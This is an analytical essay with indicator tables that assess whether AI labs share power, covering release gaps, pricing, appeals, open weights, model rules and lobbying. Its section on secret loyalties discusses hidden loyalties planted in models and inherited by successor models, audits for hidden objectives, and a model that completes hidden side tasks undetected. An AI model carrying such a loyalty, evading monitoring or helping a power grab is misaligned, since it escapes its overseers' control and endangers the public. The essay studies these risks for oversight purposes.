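| Indicator | Unit and source | Supports the claim to share power | Counts against it | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal–external gap | Days from first use by staff to general sale, from system cards and evaluators | 30 days or fewer | Over 90 days, with no reason that an outsider has confirmed | Sell a weakened version under the same name |
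| Compute serving outsiders | Share of chip-hours, from filings and analysts' estimates | 50% or more | Under 25% | Count the lab's own AI agents as customers |
| Price and free allowance | A month's ordinary use as a share of local median income, from price lists | 1% or less | Over 10% | Cut the price of a weak model and send free users to it |
| Cut-offs and appeals | Days of notice, and who decides appeals, from usage policies | Reasons, 30 days' notice except in emergencies, and an appeal to an outsider | No reason or no appeal | Leave the account open but give worse answers |
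| Lag before weights are released | Days from first sale to download, from dated releases | The model beats every open model on the day of release | No release, or release after open models have overtaken it | Publish an obsolete model |
| Portability | Hours of work to move ten standard jobs to a rival, from independent trials | Eight hours or fewer | More than a month of work | Export data in a format that no rival can read |
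| Outsiders' binding say | Number of model rules outsiders can change or veto, from charters and contracts | At least one important rule | Consultation only | Hold votes on trivial rules |
| Written bars on power grabs | Whether they cover public models, internal models and the lab's own leaders, from model rules | All three, with published tests | No mention of the lab's own leaders | Train internal models under different rules |
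| Audits for secret loyalties | Share of deliberately planted loyalties that auditors find, from audit reports | 90% or more, by outside auditors | No audit | Show auditors only the public model |
| Lobbying | Bills, positions and money, from registers and draft laws | The lab backs binding limits on itself | Its draft laws are weaker than its public aims | Work through trade groups or executives' donations |

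### How long outsiders wait

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented case of a gap between a lab's internal and public models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic first had them in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. An earlier preview went to about 150 organisations from April (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, 2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026).

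The public therefore waited between 101 and 128 days, depending on which day in February the count starts, and either figure exceeds the 90-day threshold. METR found that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long after four months.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Anthropic did give up sales. But a lab that delays a release without restricting its own staff can still use the model for research, so the delay hurts it less than it hurts a competitor with no access.

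The gap between when a lab first has a model and when it releases it also makes open-weight developers look closer to the frontier than they are. Their average lag on Epoch AI's general index is four months, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In early October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about four months after Fable 5's public release but about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of this class.

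A single release date can hide differences in what people may do with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two have identical weights. Anyone can pay for Fable, but its filters block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's filters also block some harmless work, so a biologist with a legitimate question may still have to wait after Fable's release. A fair measurement would therefore record a separate date for each restricted ability.

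A record of gaps in access should note who caused each one, because it may not have been the lab. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a software company's archive page, records that access to both models was suspended on 12 June, three days after the launch, following a US export-control directive. Two weeks later, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the government had let some American companies have Mythos. A new OpenAI model had a limited release the same day. During those weeks the government had more say than Anthropic over who could use Mythos.

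### A safety measure that scores badly on access

Anthropic's decisions of November 2026 show why a long gap needs interpretation. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, Amodei wrote (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). As an experiment, it also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it.

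The pause widens the gap between Anthropic and everyone else, and the 14-day wait limits what Anthropic gains from it. Suppose a lab normally tests a model for 30 days before selling it, and better filters take another 90. The lab's exclusive research time is the number of days on which it can use the model to build successors while nobody outside can use it at all:

exclusive research time = days until general release − days the lab waits

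| Policy | Days until general release | Lab's exclusive research time |
|---|---|---|
| No pause and no wait | 30 | 30 days |
| Pause only | 120 | 120 days |
| Pause and a 14-day wait | 120 | 106 days |
| Pause and a 90-day wait | 120 | 30 days |

In this example, the 14-day wait offsets less than a sixth of the extra advantage the pause gives the lab. A 90-day wait, the most Amodei wants the law to require at first, would offset all of it. The public would wait 120 days either way. A lab that cares about both safety and the distribution of power can therefore hold back a dangerous model without using it to pull ahead.

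The wait covers only one use of the model, so staff could still ask it for business strategy or political advice. The lab also decides which models count as advancing the frontier. But Anthropic has restricted its own use more broadly at least once. Amodei wrote that it had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Such a delay shortens the gap between internal and external access by postponing internal use.

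Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports forecasters' estimates of how much these waits would slow progress. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain.

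Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a similarly small figure. If AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He objects that Amodei wants the longer waits only if competitors must observe them too, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay unconditionally. This objection concerns the danger Anthropic accepts. Comparing the wait with the length of the gap is a better way to judge how much it limits Anthropic's advantage over others.

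A delay of more than 90 days in releasing a model should not count against a lab if an outsider has confirmed the safety reason, independent users have access in the meantime, and the lab holds back its own capabilities research for most of the delay. Anthropic partly meets these conditions. According to CyberScoop, it has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access resembling an employee's. This lets them examine the model, but it does not give access to the courts, rivals and opposition parties that might need the model to defend themselves.

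The announcement did not obviously cost Anthropic money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares opened about 7% higher that day. Even an insincere company would make an announcement that investors reward. Moving staff is a more convincing signal, and Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

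### Compute and prices

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products, which puts the company roughly at the 50% threshold. That share is a poor measure of how much compute each person gets. If a lab had a million chips and gave half to 500 million users and half to 5,000 staff, each employee would have 100 chips and each user would have a thousandth of one. The comparison exaggerates the inequality, because the staff use much of their compute to train models that the public later uses. But it shows how a lab could pass the test while each of a few thousand people directed 100,000 times as much AI work as an ordinary customer.

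Serving is also hard to distinguish from research, because labs run existing models to write training material for new ones. Anthropic's system card lists such material among the training data for its 5.1 models. Writing it takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer, so an auditor would have to check who received the output.

Prices are easier to find. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a newsletter article, gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, against $3 and $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. A job that takes in 200,000 tokens and produces 20,000 would cost $3.00 on Fable 5 and $0.90 on K3. But one model may need far fewer tokens than another for the same job, so the indicator uses a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task.

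Income matters as much as price. A $20 subscription takes 0.4% of a monthly income of $5,000 and passes the test, but it takes 10% of a monthly income of $200. A free allowance can solve this if it includes a good model. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) points out that ChatGPT is free and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. The second fact is weak evidence of wide access, because most people in any country earn less than that. OpenAI would give better evidence by publishing how many tasks a free user can complete each day on its best model.

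### Being cut off, and leaving

Counting closed accounts would miss some of the ways a lab can exclude people. Under Anthropic's abandoned policy of silently giving some customers worse answers, for example, those customers would have kept their accounts and had no closure to appeal. Researchers could look for this by sending the same questions from accounts with different histories and comparing the answers.

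OpenAI and Anthropic both let suspended users appeal, but only to the company itself. An outside tribunal would be a real but narrow transfer of power, because it could enforce the lab's rules but not change them. It also could not have helped anyone who lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a government directive. Some exclusions also have a security purpose. According to Constantin, Amodei's list of nine decisions that hurt Anthropic commercially included turning away companies under Chinese control. Such a decision lowers a lab's score on access even if it is wise.

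Switching providers is technically easy for simple uses, because Moonshot, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all offered some compatibility with OpenAI's format. Things that build up over time are harder to move, such as a model's stored memories of a user or a customised version of a closed model, whose weights stay with the provider. A trial of switching should therefore move a customer's whole working system, including a year of accumulated data, instead of a single prompt.

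Publishing weights is the strongest protection for people who want to leave, if the model is still worth having. The threshold compares a model with other open ones because a lab could easily meet a deadline by publishing an outdated model. xAI published Grok 2 about a year after launching it, when better open models were already available. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro soon after it first sold access to the model, which was still the leading open-weight model a month later.

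A short lag before releasing weights shows that a lab is sharing control, but it may be doing so recklessly. When programmers publish the code for a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Who writes the models' rules?

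Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked about a thousand people what rules AI models should follow. Both exercises influenced the labs' work, but they count as consultation because each lab kept the final decision.

Meta has shown that a company can accept binding decisions from outsiders. Its Oversight Board can order it to restore or remove individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. But the board's advice on general policy is not binding, and it has no authority over the rules for training Meta's AI models. A lab could give an independent panel similar binding power to overturn its models' refusals.

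Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model must refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This was the clearest statement of its kind from a major lab. But Anthropic said that the document covered its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it, and a conspirator inside a lab would probably prefer to use one of those specialised models.

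The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ruled out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. It also stated that humanity should control how AI is used. OpenAI writes the highest-ranking rules in that document, as Anthropic does in the constitution, so either lab could remove a prohibition before breaking it. The prohibitions would be harder to evade if a lab had to give a year's notice of any change.

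A written rule is useful only if the model follows it. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. This weakness is worrying because someone planning a power grab would claim to be acting with authority. A good test would ask the model, in the name of the lab's chief executive, to carry out a series of steps that look harmless separately, such as listing disloyal officials, drafting their dismissal letters and rerouting their communications. Publishing the share of such plots that the model refused would show outsiders how reliably it follows the rule.

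### Searching for secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share those systems with several independent groups. They consider leaders within AI projects the greatest danger, because a chief executive could direct an AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems without any other person knowing. That generation could then pass the loyalty to its successors.

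Auditors who examine only one finished model could therefore be too late or look in the wrong place. They would also need to examine the older models that wrote its training data or helped to design it. Cotra's proposal for controls against secret retraining likewise implies that one audit is not enough, since someone could retrain an honest model to be disloyal after the auditors leave.

Auditors can measure their own skill by searching for loyalties that someone has planted. In a similar exercise in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could converse with the model but not inspect its weights or training data, failed. Four teams and one planted objective are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that auditors need much more access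 than a customer has.

The success rate determines how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that the auditors never accuse a loyal model wrongly:

| Share of planted loyalties the auditors find | Chance that a model they have cleared is disloyal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The calculation assumes that a real conspirator would hide a loyalty no better than the people who planted the practice ones. A conspirator who knew the auditors' methods might hide one much better, so even the bottom row is optimistic.

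The table of contents of Anthropic's system card lists no separate section on secret loyalties, but the sections on training data, an automated audit of behaviour and the model's internal workings could provide relevant evidence. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception, but a secret loyalty designed to stay dormant would not produce either.

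### What the labs ask legislators for

Lobbying can show which promises a company wants the law to enforce. In the United States, companies' quarterly lobbying reports disclose their spending and the bills they discussed, but not whether they wanted a bill to pass or fail. Draft bills and letters to legislators are therefore more informative than spending totals.

OpenAI's June agenda opens with the principle of resisting AI's tendency to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". It supports safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, compulsory federal testing of the most capable models, and independent audits of protections for teenagers. It mentions public wealth funds as a possible part of a future economic plan. Most of these policies would limit harm or spread use and income. The agenda has no item on competition or open weights and does not propose giving the public a vote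 on model rules, although OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive.

OpenAI's conduct on state laws has been less consistent than its agenda. It opposed an earlier California safety bill in 2024. In August 2025, while legislators were considering the law it now supports, it asked the governor to treat companies as complying if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. Its agenda would let a federal law override state rules on the same risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework exists. That would simplify compliance, but companies would then have to persuade only one government instead of several.

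Executives' donations complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political fund called Leading the Future. One of the fund's early targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which the OpenAI agenda supports. Brockman's donation was personal, and OpenAI did not control how the fund spent it. Such donations would not appear in a company's own filings, so the indicator should also include political donations by its leaders. Meta has gone further and funded its own political groups that support candidates opposed to strict state AI laws.

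Anthropic's private drafting also differed from its public aims. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

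The legislation that Amodei proposed six weeks later did include licensed testers, and it would let the government block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". That standard differs substantially from one that requires an imminent catastrophe. A model with a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic within a year might well be an unacceptable risk, but a judge could doubt that the catastrophe was imminent.

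Constantin reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that Anthropic's response to the criticism was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better, and cited its role in California's safety law as one of its costly decisions. The November essay may mean that Anthropic changed its mind, or that it calls for stronger measures in its essays than in its bills. The next text it gives to Congress will be better evidence. If that text includes licensed testers and the power to block internal use, the essay was more than rhetoric.

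### The labs compared

The indicators are more useful separately than added into a total. A total would let a generous free allowance make up for a missing loyalty audit, although free questions don't protect anyone from a coup. It would also lower Anthropic's score for its pause and raise a lab's score for releasing weights recklessly. A dash means that the comparison does not yet include a value, and should not count as a bad score.

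| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal–external gap | Limited release of one model in June 2026 | 101–128 days for the first Mythos models; new general releases paused in November | – | – | – | – |
| Compute serving outsiders | About half in 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Price and free allowance | Free version of ChatGPT | $10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5 | Free version of Gemini | Free assistant in its apps | Free version of Grok | $3 and $15 per million tokens for K3 |
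| Cut-offs and appeals | Company decides appeals | Company decides appeals; dropped silent downgrading after criticism | – | – | – | Cannot withdraw downloaded copies |
| Lag before weights are released | Two smaller models only | No release | Gemma only, not Gemini | Case by case | About a year for Grok 2 | Short for K3.1 Pro |
| Portability | Rivals accept its format | Some compatibility with OpenAI | Some compatibility with OpenAI | – | Some compatibility with OpenAI | Compatible with OpenAI and Anthropic |
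| Outsiders' binding say | Consultation | Consultation | – | Binding on social media posts, not on models | – | Users can retrain their own copies |
| Written bars on power grabs | Bars mass surveillance and eroding civic participation | Names Anthropic itself, but may not cover specialised models | Dropped its bar on weapons and abusive surveillance in 2025 | – | – | – |
| Audits for secret loyalties | – | No separate section in the September 2026 system card | – | – | – | – |
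| Lobbying | Backs state safety laws; its president funded a group that opposes strict regulation | Backed California's law; leaked bill weaker than Amodei's later proposals | – | Funds groups opposed to strict state laws | – | – |
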